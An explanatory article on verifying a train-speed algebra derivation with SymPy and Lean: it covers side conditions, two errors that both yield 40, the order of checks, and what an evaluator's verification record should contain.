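The writer multiplies line 1 by v(v + 10) to get line 2, claiming that the two equations have the same solutions. The `cancel` test confirms the multiplication. The side conditions are v ≠ 0 and v ≠ −10, because line 1 is undefined at both numbers. Neither number solves line 2, since both make the left side 1200 and the right side 0, so the multiplication added no solutions. Running `solve` on each line also shows this, since it returns −40 and 30 both times. According to SymPy's *Solvers*, `solve` discards roots that make a denominator zero, so an extra root at 0 or −10 would have appeared only in the list for line 2.

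The step passes in Lean because both side conditions that `field_simp` needs follow from the hypothesis `hv`, since v + 10 is positive whenever v is. Without `hv`, the proof would fail even though the statement would still be true, so the check would be inconclusive.

Line 3 rearranges line 2 and again keeps the same solutions. The test adds the two expressions because moving everything to the other side reversed the signs. A checker that subtracted them would get 2v² + 20v − 2400 instead of zero and wrongly flag the step. Two equations with zero on the right have the same solutions if one left side is a nonzero constant times the other. Here the constant is −1, which is also the coefficient in `linear_combination -h`. The step has no side conditions and passes.

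The factorization in line 4 is an identity, true for every v. Both `expand` and `ring` confirm it, and it needs no conditions either.

Line 5 doesn't follow from line 4 alone, because −40 also solves line 4. Substituting −40 into line 1 doesn't rule it out, as it would an extraneous root introduced by squaring, since 120/(−40) − 120/(−30) = −3 + 4 = 1. The step also needs the condition v > 0, which holds because v is the speed of a moving train.

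The step passes when v > 0 is a premise. If the user declares v positive in SymPy, `solve` returns only 30 and does not report that it has dropped a root, so the user has to record the declaration.

In Lean, `mul_eq_zero` splits the product into the cases v + 40 = 0 and v − 30 = 0, and `linarith` closes each one. *Proving an or-statement with nice structure* (Oksanen, 2025) uses the same pattern for a product of three factors. The case v + 40 = 0 closes only because `hv` contradicts v = −40. In *what is unsolved `goals case h.inr`*, rzeta0 (2024) was left with an open case for x² − 3x + 2 = 0 after choosing the goal x = 1 before splitting the equation into cases.

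Together, the four theorems prove that no positive speed except 30 can satisfy line 1. Showing that 30 does satisfy it takes one more calculation: 120/30 − 120/40 = 4 − 3 = 1.

### Two errors that lead to 40

Suppose the writer factors line 3 as (v − 40)(v + 30) = 0 and concludes that v = 40. The product still has the correct v² and −1200 terms, so a quick look may miss the mistake. But SymPy expands it to v² − 10v − 1200, and subtracting this from the quadratic in line 3 leaves 20v, so the step is wrong. Any nonzero value of v is a counterexample. At v = 1, for example, the quadratic is −1189 and the product is −1209. In Lean, `ring` fails, and substituting v = 1 proves that the identity is false.

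The next step passes because v = 40 follows from the wrong factorization and v > 0, so the checker flags only the line with the mistake.

Substituting the answer into every line also locates this error, though it can't reveal a lost root. At v = 40, line 1 gives 0.6 = 1, line 2 gives 1200 = 2000 and line 3 gives 800 = 0, but line 4 gives 0 = 0. Since 40 first becomes a solution at line 4, the mistake must be in the step that produced line 4.

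A trained model can miss such errors even when the text includes a way to test for them. In an example from *LeanPRM* (2026), a proof contains a false polynomial identity followed by the words "as can be checked by expanding both sides". Lean's `ring` failed on the identity, and four commercial systems flagged it, but a small verifier trained with labels from Lean accepted the whole proof.

The other error is in the opening equation. The writer subtracts 10 instead of adding it:

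1. 120/(v − 10) − 120/v = 1
2. 120v − 120(v − 10) = v(v − 10)
3. v² − 10v − 1200 = 0
4. (v − 40)(v + 30) = 0
5. v = 40

Line 4 is the same as the wrong factorization above, but here it's correct. Every step passes in SymPy, and Lean can prove all of them. Substituting 40 into line 1 gives 4 − 3 = 1, so that check passes too. The only visible difference is that the Lean version also needs either v ≠ 10 or v > 10 as a side condition, because v > 0 no longer ensures that every denominator is nonzero. An evaluator might wonder where this condition came from, but it would be easy to accept for a train.

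Putting the speeds back into the word problem shows the error. The trip takes 3 hours at 40 km/h and 2.4 hours at 50 km/h, so going faster saves 36 minutes instead of an hour.

Both derivations describe the same two trips, one of 4 hours at 30 km/h and one of 3 hours at 40 km/h. In the wrong derivation, v is the higher speed, but the writer reports it as the actual speed. If the writer had begun with "let v be the higher speed", all five lines would have been right, and the only mistake would have been forgetting to subtract 10 at the end. An evaluator should therefore read the definition of v as carefully as the equation below it.

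### The order of checks and when to stop

For this problem, the checks run roughly from cheapest to most expensive as follows:

| Check | Wrong factorization | Wrong opening equation |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute the answer into every line | Caught and located | Missed |
| Test each step and its side conditions in SymPy | Caught and located | Missed |
| Put the answer back into the story | Caught | Caught |
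| Prove each step with Lean's built-in tactics | Caught and located | Missed |
| Use a language-model prover on the remaining steps | Not needed | Missed |
| Have someone else write the opening equation from the story | Missed | Caught |

*Orchestrating Workflows with Declarative Deterministic-Probabilistic Composition* (Gong, 2026) arranges checkers in a similar "verifier ladder". Gong estimates that a check takes milliseconds in SymPy and seconds in Sage, while a Lean proof may take tens of seconds to minutes. The workflow moves to a slower checker only when the faster check fails. This saves time when the failure is inconclusive, but a reliable counterexample should end the search, since no stronger tool can prove a false step.

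Gong's sample code also contains a test that checks very little, because it compares SymPy's derivative of an expression with SymPy's derivative of the same expression. A test of a derivation has to take one side of the comparison from the written line.

SymPy is enough to check a step if the step is a polynomial identity and the difference between its two sides expands to zero. A Lean proof would add little for line 4, though it may be worthwhile if other people will build on the result. Lean is more useful for line 5, where the conclusion depends on a premise from outside the algebra.

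*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) splits a proof into small claims and picks out the suspicious ones. SymPy tests any of these that contain only numbers. The others are translated into Lean, and if a language model judges the translation faithful, Lean has ten minutes to prove or refute the claim. A timeout counts as inconclusive.

On 350 olympiad problems, the system correctly identified the first wrong step, or the absence of one, 81.4% of the time. GPT-5.4, the model inside the system, did so 72.3% of the time when it only read the proofs. In a test on 50 problems, the full system used about 137 times as many tokens as only reading the proofs did.

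The system helped mostly by raising fewer false alarms and locating errors better. It wrongly flagged 14 of the 153 correct proofs, while the plain reading flagged 33. But each accepted 8 of the 197 faulty proofs. On 200 university problems, the system accepted 6 of 70 faulty proofs and the plain reading accepted 4. On these figures, someone mainly worried about missed errors would gain little from using the system.

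Some of this work is avoidable for algebra. The system's SymPy check doesn't accept variables, so the wrong factorization of the train quadratic would have to be checked in Lean, even though SymPy's `expand` can refute it almost instantly.

For a derivation like this one, it makes sense to run both substitutions and all the SymPy tests every time, and to use Lean only on steps that are still open or that depend on several premises. The writer should correct a refuted step before anyone works on the lines that depend on it. A step that reaches the evaluator's preset time limit should go to a person as inconclusive.

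### What to give the evaluator

The evaluator needs the Lean statements as well as the verdicts, because an unfaithful translation can still be marked "passed". When experts reviewed 135 translations from FaithSieve, they judged 20 unfaithful, and the system's own check had accepted 13 of those.

Two recent papers contain useful models for such a record. *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) lists each formalized result with its Lean theorem name and a status, such as "exact, all h ≠ 0". It marks definitions separately, since they have no proof. It also states that the code contains no `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof, and uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

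*Transmission representation of the Josephson free energy beyond the short-junction limit* (2026), a physics paper, divides the hypotheses of each main result into model assumptions, physical conditions and technical conditions. For the train, they would be:

- Model assumptions: the train keeps a steady speed, and both trips cover the same 120 km.
- Physical condition: v > 0.
- Technical conditions: v ≠ 0 and v + 10 ≠ 0, which both follow from v > 0.

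The physics paper also lists software that Lean doesn't check, including the Python program that turns Lean statements into the printed equations. A record for the train should likewise include the fact that someone typed the five lines into SymPy and Lean by hand, and whether anyone compared the typed versions with the original.

The rest of the record could look like this:

| Part | Tested | Assumption | Verdict |
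|---|---|---|---|
| Story to line 1 | Only through the final answer | Steady speed, same distance | Not checked directly |
| Line 1 to line 2 | `cancel`, `solve`, Lean | v > 0 in Lean | Pass |
| Line 2 to line 3 | `expand`, Lean | None | Pass |
| Line 3 to line 4 | `expand`, Lean | None | Pass |
| Line 4 to line 5 | `solve`, Lean | v > 0, from the story | Pass; refuted without it |
| Answer in the story | 4 hours at 30 km/h, 3 hours at 40 km/h | Steady speed, same distance | Pass |

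Every check in this derivation gave a definite result. If one had stayed inconclusive, the record should give the exact statement, the values tried, the tactics or provers used and the time limit, so that the evaluator doesn't repeat these attempts. It should also give the reason the check failed, because a failed translation means someone has to rewrite the statement, while a timeout on a correctly translated statement means someone still has to find a proof or a counterexample.

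The record should list what nobody checked, even if it seems minor. Here that includes whether a real train could keep a steady speed for the whole trip. For the derivation that starts with the wrong equation, the four algebra rows would again be marked "pass", with v > 10 among the assumptions. The last row would show 3 hours at 40 km/h and 2.4 hours at 50 km/h, and would be marked "refuted".
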